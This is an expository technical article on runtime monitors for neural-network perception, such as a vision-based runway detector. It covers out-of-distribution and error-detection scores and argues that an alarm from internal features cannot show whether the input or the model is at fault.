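# Why an alarm from a model's internal features does not show whether the input or the model is at fault

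## Runtime monitors and what they read

A runtime monitor is a component that checks a machine-learning model in operation and accepts or rejects each input or prediction. Engineers attach one to a neural network because even a well-trained network makes mistakes, often with high confidence. Monitors are older than neural networks. In conventional safety engineering, a monitor checks measured quantities against a rule that experts wrote in advance. For example, a factory robot must stop when the nearest obstacle is closer than its braking distance. Such rules are hard to write for camera images because nobody can define what a pedestrian looks like in terms of pixel values, which is why engineers use neural networks for the task.

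Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023), in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, point to a second difficulty. A conventional monitor can often read the true state of the system, but a perception monitor has no correct answer to compare with the network's answer. If it had one, the network would be unnecessary. The monitor therefore relies on indirect signs, such as a second sensor that disagrees, an object that vanishes between two video frames, or numbers inside the network that look unlike those from training. Many researchers have studied monitors that use these internal numbers, which require no extra sensor and no special knowledge of the task. These researchers call an input in-distribution (ID) if it comes from the distribution that produced the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) otherwise.

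### One image through a runway detector

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, built a small system for vision-based landing, in which an aircraft works out its position from where the runway appears in a camera image. Their detector is YOLOv5-n, a smaller version of a common object-detection network. They tuned it on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways, made with Google Earth Studio, and tested it on 2,212 images of 79 other runways.

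One of those test images enters the network as a grid of pixel values. The first layer computes weighted sums of these values, applies a simple non-linear function to each sum and hands the results to the second layer, which does the same with the numbers it receives. A frequent choice of non-linear function is the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. If $f^l$ stands for the computation of layer $l$, a network with $L$ layers computes

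$$f(x) = f^L(\dots f^2(f^1(x))),$$

and the hidden features of image $x$ at layer $l$ are the numbers that have come out by then, $f^{1\to l}(x) = f^l(\dots f^1(x))$. Features from early layers stay close to the raw picture. Later ones have more to do with what the network makes of it.

Near the end, the detector computes logits, which are raw class scores that can take any value. It uses these and its other final numbers to produce a prediction consisting of a rectangle around the supposed runway, a class label and a confidence score. Dario and colleagues discard every detection with a confidence below 0.695. They count a remaining detection as correct only if the area its rectangle shares with the true one is at least 0.7 of the area the two cover together. An image counts as an error if the detector misses the runway or reports one that is not there.

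### Three places to read

A runtime monitor can read a model's input, its hidden features or its output. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) use this division in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* to sort the monitors that engineers add to a finished model. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026), guidance from the European aviation safety agency EASA makes a similar division between the input, the output and the "situation representation", meaning the network's internal picture of the scene.

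The runway team measures four properties of each picture: brightness, saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied the pixel values are) and the amount of edges. Their monitor rejects a picture if any of the four lies in the extreme tail of the training values. It is an input-only monitor because it never uses the detector's features or predictions, so replacing the detector would not change which pictures it rejects. Ferreira and colleagues note that this makes the monitor easy to develop separately, but that it is hard to foresee which inputs a particular model will fail on without looking at the model.

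A feature monitor reads a network's hidden layers. This is useful because two networks trained on the same data can react differently to the same new picture, so we can't tell what either has learned from the data alone. The drawback is that someone has to choose which layer to read, and the field has no settled guidance on this. In the survey by Ferreira and colleagues, different layers and methods do best on different datasets.

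Output monitors require the least computation because they need only the logits or the final probabilities. Like hidden features, these values depend on both the image and the network's weights.

### Building a feature monitor

*Gaussian-Based and Outside-the-Box Runtime Monitoring Join Forces* (Hashemi, Křetínský and colleagues, 2024) divides monitoring into three steps, which most feature monitors follow. The engineer first runs the trained network over its training images again, without changing the weights, and records the hidden features at a chosen layer, usually one close to the output. Many designs keep only the features of images that the network classified correctly, so that the record describes successful processing. The engineer then replaces the thousands of recorded vectors with a compact summary.

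The second step sets a threshold, using images left out of the summary. Hashemi and colleagues chose theirs so that the monitor stays silent on 90% of correctly classified ID images, which by design leaves a false alarm on about one in ten. In the third step, when the monitor is in operation, it compares each new image's features with the summary and raises an alarm if the mismatch exceeds the threshold. The methods differ mainly in the summary they use.

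### The Mahalanobis distance

The obvious way to summarize a single neuron's training values is by their mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The z-score of a new value $v$ is $(v-\mu)/\sigma$. If the values follow a bell curve, about 99.7% of them have a z-score between −3 and 3.

Checking neurons one at a time ignores how they vary together. Suppose two neurons each have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation in training was 0.9, so they usually rose and fell together. One new image gives the features (2, 2) and another gives (2, −2). Each value is only two standard deviations from its mean, so both images pass, even though the second departs strongly from the training pattern because its features have opposite signs. The Mahalanobis distance accounts for this by measuring distance relative to the covariance, the table of how strongly each pair of neurons varies together.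 The squared distance from the mean is about 4 for the first image and 80 for the second.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, made this into a score for classifiers. Write $h(x)$ for the hidden features of image $x$, $N_c$ for the number of training images of class $c$ and $N$ for the number of all training images. The summary consists of one mean per class and one covariance for all classes:

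$$\mu_c = \frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{i:\,y_i=c} h(x_i), \qquad \Sigma = \frac{1}{N}\sum_c\sum_{i:\,y_i=c}(h(x_i)-\mu_c)(h(x_i)-\mu_c)^\top.$$

The score of a new image is minus its squared distance to the nearest class mean:

$$M(x) = \max_c \; -(h(x)-\mu_c)^\top\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(h(x)-\mu_c).$$

The score $M(x)$ is at most zero, and it falls as the features move away from every class. The alarm sounds when $M(x)$ drops below the threshold. Lee and colleagues also compute the score at several layers and take a weighted sum of the results. They change each test image slightly to raise its score, which in their experiments widened the gap in scores between familiar and foreign images.

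The method assumes that the features of each class follow a Gaussian distribution. Lee and colleagues justify this by noting that a classifier built on that assumption, with a covariance shared across classes, gives class probabilities of the same form as an ordinary network's final layer. This makes the assumption reasonable but doesn't prove it for any given network. In their tutorial, Cheng and colleagues are more wary of arbitrary Gaussian assumptions and recommend Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for every distribution with a finite variance. It guarantees only that at least 89% of values lie within three standard deviations of the mean, compared with 99.7% for a Gaussian.

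### The box abstraction

The monitor in *Outside the Box* (Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling, 2019) uses ranges rather than distributions. It records the smallest and largest value that each neuron took on the training images of a class. Together, these ranges form the smallest box with sides parallel to the axes that contains all the recorded features.

Their toy example has a layer of two neurons. Five training images of one class give the features (0.02, 0.33), (0.04, 0.30), (0, 0.27), (0, 0.30) and (0, 0.39), so the box runs from 0 to 0.04 on the first neuron and from 0.27 to 0.39 on the second. When a new image arrives, the monitor checks its features only against the boxes of the class the network predicts. If the network predicts this class, features of (0.03, 0.35) pass, but features of (0.10, 0.35) raise an alarm because one value outside its interval is enough. Features that fall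 only in another class's box also raise an alarm.

If the training features of a class form two separate clumps, a single box around both also covers the empty space between them, and the monitor misses a strange image whose features land there. Henzinger and colleagues therefore sort the features of each class into clusters and draw a box around each cluster. They can also enlarge the boxes a little to reduce false alarms. Whatever the settings, the monitor never rejects an image used to build it.

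Dario and colleagues put a monitor of this kind on the runway detector. It reads the logits for each detected rectangle, and its boxes enclose only the logits of correct detections in the training set. It sits almost at the output but uses the method of a feature monitor.

One extreme training image can stretch a box. Hashemi and colleagues compared boxes with a Gaussian monitor, which gives each neuron an interval covering about 95% of its training values and takes a vote across neurons. They then combined the two methods by fitting such intervals within clusters. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, the combined monitor flagged 21.7% of the ID images that the network misclassified, and the earlier Gaussian monitor flagged 10.8%. An alarm that went off at random on a tenth of all images would have flagged 10% of these errors. Both monitors did much better on German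 traffic signs, where the combined monitor flagged 49.9% of errors and the Gaussian monitor 41.1%.

### Stored activation patterns

The monitor in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka, 2018) records only whether each neuron was on (above zero) or off, so each image produces a string of ones and zeros. For each class, the monitor stores every string that a correctly classified training image produced. It raises an alarm when a new image's string is not among those stored for the predicted class.

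Applied strictly, this rule rejects far too many inputs, because a layer of 40 neurons has about a trillion possible strings. The monitor therefore accepts any string within a Hamming distance γ of a stored one, meaning that the two differ in at most γ positions. With γ = 1, a monitor that has stored 001 also accepts 101, 011 and 000.

Cheng and colleagues tested the monitor on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with a network that misclassified 1.19% of the validation images. With the strict setting, γ = 0, the monitor flagged 7.66% of the images, and 10.7% of those were misclassified. With the more tolerant γ = 2, it flagged only 0.6%, and 31.7% of those were misclassified. The tolerant setting's alarms were more likely to indicate an error, but it missed more errors. These figures imply that the strict setting caught about two thirds of the network's errors and the tolerant setting about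 a sixth. On stop signs, with γ = 3, 54.5% of the flagged images were misclassified. The network had classified the rest correctly, and nobody had introduced a shift in the data.

### Two scores from the output

The simplest score of all uses the probabilities that a classifier reports. The softmax function turns the logits $f_1(x), \dots, f_K(x)$ of $K$ classes into positive numbers that add up to 1, and the score is the largest of them:

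$$\text{MSP}(x) = \max_c \frac{e^{f_c(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}}.$$

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed this maximum softmax probability as a baseline, raising an alarm when it is low. They reported that a digit classifier given random noise still assigned its predicted digit an average probability of 91%. The score is still useful because out-of-distribution and misclassified images tend to score lower than correctly classified ones, even when all the scores are high.

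The energy score, from Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, keeps something that softmax throws away. In its simplest form it is

$$E(x) = -\log \sum_c e^{f_c(x)}.$$

Two images with the logits (10, 2, 1) and (5, −3, −4) have the same gaps between classes, so softmax gives both a top probability of 0.9995, but their energies are −10 and −5. Energy depends on how large the logits are overall, and training tends to lower it for images like those in the training set, so the alarm sounds when energy is high. In a real example from Liu and colleagues, a CIFAR-10 photograph and a picture of a house number from another dataset have softmax scores of 1.0 and 0.99, but energies of −11.19 and −7.11.

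Both scores miss any part of the features that the final layer does not pass on to the logits, as *CORE* (2026) describes. A foreign image that happens to produce large, confident logits raises no alarm. Scores computed from the features can in principle capture what the logits leave out, but the same comparison found that their performance varied more than any other family's between convolutional networks and transformers, the two main architectures for images.

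### Measuring a score

To test a score, researchers usually mix ID images with images from another dataset and measure how well the score separates the two. The two most common measures are AUROC and FPR95. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. FPR95 is the false positive rate at the threshold that gives a 95% true positive rate. ID images are usually the positives, so FPR95 is the share of OOD images accepted when the threshold accepts 95% of ID images, and a false positive is a missed alarm. Work on safety monitors often reverses this convention. Dario and colleagues, for example, count a rejection as a positive, so a false positive is a false alarm.

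Suppose twenty ID images and ten OOD images receive a score on which high means familiar:

| Images | Scores |
|---|---|
| 20 ID | eighteen at 9, one at 6, one at 2 |
| 10 OOD | two at 7, two at 4, six at 1 |

The AUROC is the share of the 200 ID-OOD pairs in which the ID image scores higher. The eighteen ID images at 9 score higher in all 180 of their pairs, the one at 6 in eight and the one at 2 in six. That makes 194 of 200, or 0.97. Accepting 95% of the ID images, nineteen of twenty, requires a threshold of 6. The two OOD images at 7 then also pass, so FPR95 is 20% even though the AUROC looks nearly perfect.

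FPR95 and AUROC diverge in the same way in real results. Liu and colleagues replaced the softmax score with an energy score on a network trained on CIFAR-10. Averaged over six out-of-distribution datasets, this cut FPR95 from 51% to 33% but raised AUROC only from 0.909 to 0.919. On one of the six, a collection of textures, FPR95 improved but AUROC got worse.

### What is still in use

The field began with conference papers published from 2017 to 2022, ranging from the softmax baseline to a nearest-neighbour score that measures the distance from new features to the closest stored ones. Their methods remain in use. The 2026 review by Dario and colleagues still builds its catalogue around boxes, activation patterns, Mahalanobis distance, nearest neighbours, softmax and energy. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) uses the last four as baselines. Much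 new work refines an old score. *MM++* (2026) scales features from several layers to equal length, then computes one Mahalanobis distance over them. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) combines two older ideas, grouping the training images by activation pattern and drawing a box around each group.

No method has emerged as the best choice for every setting. Krumpl et al. (2026), in *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection*, note that many of these methods perform quite differently on large medical and industrial benchmarks than in the settings they were designed for. *VOLTA* (2026) also reports from earlier work that many scores that beat softmax at detecting unfamiliar images are worse than softmax at telling the network's right answers from its wrong ones on familiar images.

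Detecting wrong answers and detecting unfamiliar inputs are different tasks, and Hendrycks and Gimpel separated them from the start. Their softmax score distinguished right from wrong answers on CIFAR-10 with an AUROC of 0.93, and CIFAR-10 photographs from pictures of unrelated scenes with an AUROC of 0.95. The score did about equally well at both tasks, so a low value by itself favours neither explanation. Papers on the other scores describe their alarms in different terms. Lee and colleagues call the sample abnormal, while Cheng and colleagues, who use activation patterns, say the decision lacks support from training. Henzinger and colleagues conclude that the network "has processed the input in an unusual way", and their monitor then warns of a possibly novel input. When the score of a runway image crosses the threshold, it is unclear whether the alarm reveals something about the picture,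 something about the detector, or only that the two did not go together as they did in training.

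## Unusual inputs, wrong predictions and the model's scope

An alarm on a runway image could mean that the aircraft is flying in conditions the detector was not designed for, that the image is unlike the training images, or that the detector has put the runway in the wrong place. Any one of these can be true without the other two. Papers on monitoring often conflate them, so it helps to treat each as a set of images and see where the sets overlap.

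### Three sets of images

The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions under which engineers intend a system to work. The idea comes from the safety engineering of automated cars. For their runway detector, Dario and colleagues specify that the aircraft must be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles out and at most four degrees to either side of the approach path, in clear daylight, with one marked runway fully in view. An image belongs to the ODD if the camera took it under those conditions. Most of these conditions concern the aircraft and the weather, so checking them usually requires other sensors as well as the image.

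The in-distribution (ID) domain, $\mathcal{D}_{ID}$, is the set of all ID images. It depends on the training data people actually collected, even if they meant to collect something different.

The third set depends on the network. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, write $\mathcal{X}$ for all possible inputs, $f(x)$ for the network's answer and $\Omega(x)$ for the true one. The model scope is the set of inputs on which the two agree:

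$$\mathcal{D}_f = \{x \in \mathcal{X} : f(x) = \Omega(x)\}.$$

An input outside this set is out of model scope (OMS), meaning only that the model's prediction for it is wrong, whatever the cause. Two networks with different weights will probably have different scopes, even if they were trained on the same data. Anyone with a labelled dataset can check which of its images are in a model's scope, but listing the whole scope is impossible because it would require the true answer for every possible image.

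Nothing in these definitions places one set inside another. Some illustrative runway images show the combinations:

| Image | In ODD | In $\mathcal{D}_{ID}$ | In $\mathcal{D}_f$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary approach, runway found | yes | yes | yes |
| Ordinary approach, runway missed | yes | yes | no |
| Clear approach over desert, absent from training, runway found | yes | no | yes |
| The same approach, runway missed | yes | no | no |
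| Approach in fog, absent from training, runway found | no | no | yes |
| Training image from too steep an angle, runway found | no | yes | yes |

The last row describes a common situation. Dario and colleagues draw $\mathcal{D}_{ID}$ inside the ODD because, they argue, engineers should collect training data to match the specification. Yet only 7,868 of their 12,212 training images (64%) met the position and angle limits, and they had to delete the rest before training. They also draw the model scope inside the ODD, reasoning that nobody should run the detector outside it. Their results imply that the detector was right on about 78% of the test images outside the limits and 80% of those inside. In this experiment, whether an image was inside the ODD was therefore a poor predictor of whether the detector would fail.

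The term "model scope" has a second meaning in aviation. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* defines an image as in scope if the network's internal representation contains the meaningful features that its final stage relies on. An image that the model gets right without those features is therefore out of scope, although it would be in scope if the test were correctness. Correctness is easier to check because it requires no theory of which features matter.

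### Misinterpretation and other kinds of error

A misinterpretation is a model's wrong reading of an input that contains enough information for a right one. Dario and colleagues use "ill-interpretation" to mean much the same thing but don't define it. One way to test for a misinterpretation is to imagine a perfectly trained expert who sees only the image and must choose from the same list of answers as the network. If the expert would choose correctly and the network doesn't, the network has misinterpreted the image. *Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity* (Weiss, García Gómez and Tonella, 2022) uses such an imaginary expert to define ambiguity.

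An image is corrupted when blur, noise, fog or something similar degrades it but leaves its true label unchanged. The term applies whether or not the network classifies the image correctly. The network is at fault if it misclassifies a slightly blurred truck that anyone can recognize. If the blur has erased the truck, the network's answer is still wrong, but the image no longer contains the information needed to identify the truck.

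A novel image shows something that is not among the classifier's possible answers, such as a frog when the only answers are cat and dog. Every available answer is wrong, so the image is outside the scope of any classifier limited to those answers. The expert would fail too, so this is not a misinterpretation.

Weiss and colleagues call an image $x$ truly ambiguous if $P(c \mid x) > 0$ for more than one class $c$, as with a scrawled digit that could be a 4 or a 9. Ambiguity in this sense is a property of the image, so a digit that any person would read at once is not ambiguous, even if a network gives two classes similar probabilities.

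An adversarial image has been altered, often imperceptibly, to make a network fail. A successful attack is a clear case of misinterpretation, since the expert would not be fooled. Researchers disagree about whether the image is also out-of-distribution (OOD). Guérin and colleagues list adversarial attacks as one of three kinds of OOD data, and Weiss and colleagues agree, but Dario and colleagues give them as an example of in-distribution errors. Guérin, Delmas and Guiochet co-wrote both the Guérin and the Dario papers.

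These distinctions affect what monitors detect. Weiss and colleagues generated ambiguous images and tested 16 monitors on four kinds of difficult input. Two of the monitors gave these AUROCs for telling difficult inputs from ordinary handwritten digits (the invalid inputs were pictures of clothing):

| Monitor | Ambiguous | Adversarial | Corrupted | Invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax probability | 0.96 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
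| Mahalanobis distance of features | 0.31 | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.98 |

An AUROC of 0.31 is worse than chance. Ambiguous digits usually lay closer to the training features than ordinary digits did, so the feature monitor was least likely to sound an alarm on the images with no single right answer. A clothing classifier showed a similar pattern. Weiss and colleagues chose these two very simple datasets partly because simple images keep the causes of failure separate. The causes may overlap more in photographs.

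### Where the definitions strain

The desert approach in the first table has many real counterparts. *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, by Averly and Chao, compares two networks that sort photographs into the classes of ImageNet, a large standard dataset. They are an ordinary ResNet50 and CLIP, which was trained on much more varied data. On sketches of the same classes, the ResNet50 was right 24% of the time and CLIP 36%. On images in various artistic styles, the figures were 36% and 61%. CLIP did worse on newer photographs collected in much the same way as ImageNet, with 60% against 72%. Each network does better than the other on some inputs, so neither network's scope contains the other's. A rule that rejects every sketch would discard many correct answers, and more of them with CLIP than with the ResNet50.

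The opposite case, an ordinary input that the network misclassifies, is just as easy to find. The ResNet-34 that Guérin and colleagues used misclassifies 127 of its 50,000 training images, which are in-distribution if anything is.

It is much harder to say where the in-distribution domain ends. Guérin and colleagues took test images from CIFAR-10 and brightened them step by step:

| Brightness factor | Accuracy of the network |
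|---|---|
| 1 (original) | 0.937 |
| 2 | 0.804 |
| 3 | 0.552 |
| 4 | 0.379 |

Accuracy falls at every step, and no step marks the beginning of OOD. At factor 2 the images differ visibly from the training set, but the network still gets four out of five right. Anyone who builds a benchmark from these images has to pick a cut-off, and a monitor's measured performance will depend on that choice. Guérin and colleagues also cite a finding that, in spaces with as many dimensions as images have, test points almost never lie between training points. Taken strictly, this finding leaves only the training images as undisputed members of $\mathcal{D}_{ID}$.

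They consider calling a set of images out-of-distribution (OOD) when the network's accuracy on it drops below a chosen level. This definition is clear enough, but it makes OOD a property of whole sets and of a particular network. It could reveal that a deployed system is getting worse over time, but not whether the single image that triggered an alarm is OOD.

The model scope avoids this difficulty because each prediction is either right or wrong, whatever the brightness. Its weakness is that $\Omega(x)$ has to exist and be unique. One of the brightened photographs, originally of a dog, is so washed out that Guérin and colleagues ask whether it should still count as a dog. An ambiguous digit raises the same problem. If the annotator labelled it 4 and the network predicts 9, the digit is out of scope, but if a different annotator had labelled it 9, it would be in scope for the same network.

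Such images seem to be rare. Weiss and colleagues checked the 300 digits, out of 10,000, on which a classifier's output was most uncertain and found only 18 that might be ambiguous. But they can matter more than their number suggests. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, looked at the classifier's errors that two monitors had passed with the most confidence on CIFAR-10. The images tended to be ambiguous or mislabelled, so some of the worst failures counted against a monitor are actually labelling mistakes.

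### What a perfect OOD detector would miss

Many researchers test monitors on OOD detection, hoping it will stand in for detecting errors. Guérin and colleagues tested how well it does. They paired each of three in-distribution datasets (CIFAR-10, the similar but hundred-class CIFAR-100, and images of house numbers) with nine OOD sets. Three of the nine contained novel classes, three brightened, blurred or pixelated images, and three adversarial attacks. They tested the 27 pairs with two network architectures, giving 54 scenarios.

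Their first experiment needed no real monitor. They knew which images were OOD, so they could simulate a detector that rejects all of those and nothing else, and then count how many of the network's errors it caught. If $n_{in}$ and $n_{out}$ are the numbers of ID and OOD images, and $e_{in}$ and $e_{out}$ are the network's error rates on them, the perfect detector's score at catching errors is

$$\text{recall} = \frac{n_{out}\,e_{out}}{n_{out}\,e_{out} + n_{in}\,e_{in}}, \qquad \text{precision} = e_{out}.$$

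Recall is the share of errors that the detector rejects, and precision is the share of its rejections that are errors. Novel classes are the most favourable case, because the network is always wrong on them and precision is 1. Even so, the median recall over 18 scenarios was below 0.93, so the detector typically missed more than 7% of the errors, all of them familiar images that the network had misclassified. Recall was lower for altered images and adversarial attacks. Precision was lower too, because the network had classified many of the rejected images correctly. In the brightness series, for example, the formula gives a recall of 0.88 and a precision of 0.45 for equal numbers of original images and images at factor 3.

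The figure of 0.93 depends on both the network and the mixture of images. If only one image in a hundred, rather than one in two, belongs to a novel class, a perfect OOD detector's recall on the CIFAR-10 network, which has an error rate of 6.3%, drops to 0.14, because almost all the errors now occur on familiar images. A more accurate network would raise the recall. Whatever the mixture or network, an OOD detector can catch errors on familiar images only by wrongly rejecting those images.

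The second experiment compared six real monitors: the Mahalanobis distance, the box abstraction, softmax, energy, and the last two again with ReAct, which clips the largest feature values before the network computes its logits. Guérin and colleagues ran a statistical test on every pair across the 54 scenarios, first with OOD images as the target and then with errors, and the rankings changed. The box abstraction clearly had the highest recall only when the target was errors, and the benefit of ReAct was also easiest to see with that target. A team that chose its monitor from an OOD benchmark could therefore pick the wrong one for detecting errors.

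The same reasoning supports building the summary only from correctly classified images, as some designers of feature monitors had already done on intuition. Misclassified training images belong to $\mathcal{D}_{ID}$ but not to the model scope, so a monitor meant to describe the scope should leave them out. In a two-dimensional projection of the features, they also lay far from the main cluster of their class and stretched the box around it. Without them, the mean recall of a simple box monitor rose from 0.75 to 0.77, while its precision stayed at 0.68 to two decimal places. The gain was small but appeared consistently across the scenarios.

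### Judging monitors by the errors they catch

Averly and Chao reached the same conclusion from a dispute about altered images. Some researchers wanted monitors to reject every sketch or blurred photograph as OOD, and others wanted classifiers to handle them all. Averly and Chao point out that each rule makes sense only for an extreme classifier, one that always fails on such images or one that never does. For any real classifier, they propose that the monitor should accept whatever the classifier gets right and reject whatever it gets wrong. The target label of an image $x$ with true class $y$ is then

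$$z = \begin{cases} +1 \text{ (accept)} & \text{if } f(x) = y, \\ -1 \text{ (reject)} & \text{if } f(x) \neq y. \end{cases}$$

This rule rejects all novel images automatically, along with misread images of any origin.

It also changes where the threshold should go. Researchers usually set it to accept 95% of all ID images, including those the network misclassifies. Averly and Chao set it to accept 95% of the correctly classified ones instead. Misclassified images tend to have lower scores, so this allows a stricter threshold, which rejected more novel images with all five scores they tested. No score was best at everything, but softmax was best at catching errors on familiar images and generally best on altered ones. Classifiers with higher accuracy also tended to make errors that were easier to detect, although one network with a newer training recipe was an exception.

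In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) distinguish an "outlier label", which records whether an image differs from the training data, from a "failure label", which records whether the classifier got it wrong. They give the example of a classifier of apes and bears that is shown an ape of an unfamiliar breed. If it answers "ape", the answer is correct and should be accepted under the failure label, but it might be rejected under the outlier label. They observe that most papers on OOD detection state that their aim is to detect failures, but measure how well methods detect outliers.

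Their benchmark compared scores from four research communities on six datasets with a realistic range of changes, such as new hospitals, new subtypes of a class and 15 kinds of image corruption. No published method beat the softmax baselines across that range. Methods designed for OOD detection did best when the new images were unrelated to the task, and lost most of their advantage on subtler changes. Earlier comparisons may also have understated softmax's performance, because at the usual 32-bit precision many of the highest probabilities round to exactly 1 and become tied. For one transformer on CIFAR-10, storing more digits raised the AUROC for detecting errors from 0.86 to 0.95.

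Later work has mostly confirmed this picture, while making it harder to name a winner. Traub and colleagues reran the benchmark with a different measure because the original one, the error rate among accepted predictions averaged over all thresholds, gives far too much weight to a few confident errors. They count errors that get through as a share of all predictions. With accuracy $a$, the average over all thresholds is

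$$\text{AUGRC} = (1-\text{AUROC})\,a(1-a) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-a)^2,$$

where the AUROC is for telling right answers from wrong ones. A better monitor lowers the first term only, and a better classifier lowers the total. This measure changed the top three of 13 methods on five of the six datasets, so researchers who agree to count errors can still disagree about the best monitor. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) also reports that rankings are unstable across datasets, architectures and ways of training. According to the summary of the field in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026), elaborate scores still rarely beat the simple ones at detecting failures.

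Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, keep the goal but doubt that one score can reach it. They use one score to reject OOD images and softmax to reject doubtful answers on the rest, each with its own threshold. The extra threshold can't lower the best result, because an engineer can always set it to accept everything, so only the size of the gain matters. On CIFAR-100, the best F1 (a combination of precision and recall, here for accepting correct answers) rose from 0.570 to at most 0.592 when the OOD images were very different from the training data, and from 0.674 to at most 0.677 when they were similar. In a separate check with thresholds fixed in advance, the two scores together reached 0.260, compared with 0.244 for softmax alone and 0.249 for the other score alone.

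These groups disagree about scores and measures, but they largely agree that a monitor's purpose is to stop wrong predictions and that researchers should judge it by how many it stops. Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, say explicitly that it makes no difference whether the rejected image was in-distribution. On this view, no one needs to know what caused an alarm. If a monitor rejects a runway detection, the pilot should ignore the detection and fly by other means, whether the cause was fog or a badly trained network. The argument is sound for deciding whether to use a prediction, and it replaces a vague target with one that anyone can compute from labelled data.

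A monitor can reject an image without anyone knowing the cause, but it does so more reliably if someone anticipated the likely causes when choosing its threshold. Guérin and colleagues gave each score the threshold that worked best on the test data, which no engineer could know beforehand. Dang and colleagues tuned thresholds under four assumptions about what the engineer can foresee and recorded 1,728 outcomes. Thresholds worked best when the tuning data included the kind of threat that the monitor would later face. Adding a pool of other threats did not make up for leaving that kind out, and engineers with no idea what to expect did better to tune on ordinary data alone.

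Some researchers also care about unusual inputs for their own sake. Jaeger and colleagues accept the outlier label where there is no classifier to make errors, as in a search for anomalies in unlabelled data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) keeps "is this point out-of-distribution?" as the question to answer and criticises the standard methods for answering a different one. Dario and colleagues hold that a system should not make even correct detections outside the ODD, because nobody designed it to work there. Rejecting a prediction also does not prevent similar errors later. To repair the system, an engineer has to know whether to change the data, the network or the conditions of use.

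## The argument that a feature alarm does not identify its cause

When a feature monitor rejects a runway image, the image may be unusual or the detector may have misinterpreted it. Dario and colleagues argue that an engineer can't tell which from the alarm. Hidden features and outputs contain "information on both the input data and the model interpretation", so an anomaly in them could come from out-of-distribution (OOD) data or from a misinterpretation by the model.

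They use this point to reclassify monitors. In their scheme, an OOD monitor may examine only the input and any extra data recorded with it. A monitor that reads features or outputs is an out-of-model-scope (OMS) monitor, even if its inventors called it an OOD monitor, and engineers should judge it by the wrong predictions it catches. Box abstractions, the Mahalanobis distance and nearest-neighbour scores therefore all become OMS monitors. The new name suits the purpose of these monitors better, but it doesn't fit every alarm, because feature monitors often reject correct predictions too.

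The argument has four steps. Let $\theta$ be the network's weights, $h_\theta(x)$ the hidden features of image $x$, and $s$ the monitor's scoring rule.

1. The monitor computes the score $s(h_\theta(x))$, which depends on both the image and the weights.
2. An unusual image and a misread ordinary image can produce the same score.
3. The monitor has no other information about the image or the network.
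4. Therefore an alarm does not determine which of the two occurred.

The conclusion follows from the premises, because a monitor that has only one value to go on cannot distinguish two situations that give the same value. Any objection must therefore dispute a premise. Because step 2 says only "can", a single pair of images with the same score is enough to rule out a guarantee that the score identifies the cause, but it does not show how often such pairs occur.

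### Two images at the same distance

Suppose a monitor reads two neurons. The class "runway" has its mean at (0, 0) and the identity matrix as its covariance, so the Mahalanobis distance is ordinary straight-line distance. The alarm sounds beyond a distance of 3. A picture taken in fog gives the features (1, 3). A clear picture of an ordinary approach, in which the detector mistakes a taxiway for the runway, gives (3, 1). Their distances are

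$$\sqrt{1^2+3^2} = \sqrt{3^2+1^2} = \sqrt{10} \approx 3.16.$$

Both pictures raise an alarm with the same score, so an engineer who logged only the scores can't tell which picture was foggy. The engineer could tell if the features were also logged and earlier tests had shown that fog raises the second neuron's activation and taxiways raise the first's.

A third picture is clear, but the detector misreads it. Its features are (1, 3), the same as the foggy picture's, so nothing computed from the features can distinguish the two. Their pixels differ plainly, but the network discarded that difference before the monitored layer.

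Information is therefore lost in three stages, as the picture is reduced to features, the features to a score, and the score to a yes or no. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, quantify the loss between features and score. One of their image classifiers has 768 features in its last hidden layer, which the maximum softmax probability reduces to a single number. For any given image, small changes to the features in the 767 directions perpendicular to that number's gradient leave it unchanged, to a first approximation.

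Their derivation concerns softmax, but the same geometry applies to any smooth, single-number score. In the two-neuron example, the monitor's score depends only on distance from the centre, so the points (1, 3) and (3, 1), which lie on the same circle, get the same score.

Logging all the features avoids this loss but not the earlier one. Let $U$ be the set of unusual images, $R$ the set of ordinary images that the network misreads, and $A$ the region of feature space in which the alarm sounds. The features separate these two causes for every alarm only if

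$$h_\theta(U) \cap h_\theta(R) \cap A = \varnothing,$$

meaning that no point in the alarm region can come from both sets. Nobody can confirm this for a real network by testing examples, because neither set has a complete list of members. A test can find an overlap but can't rule one out.

### The same alarm under different conditions

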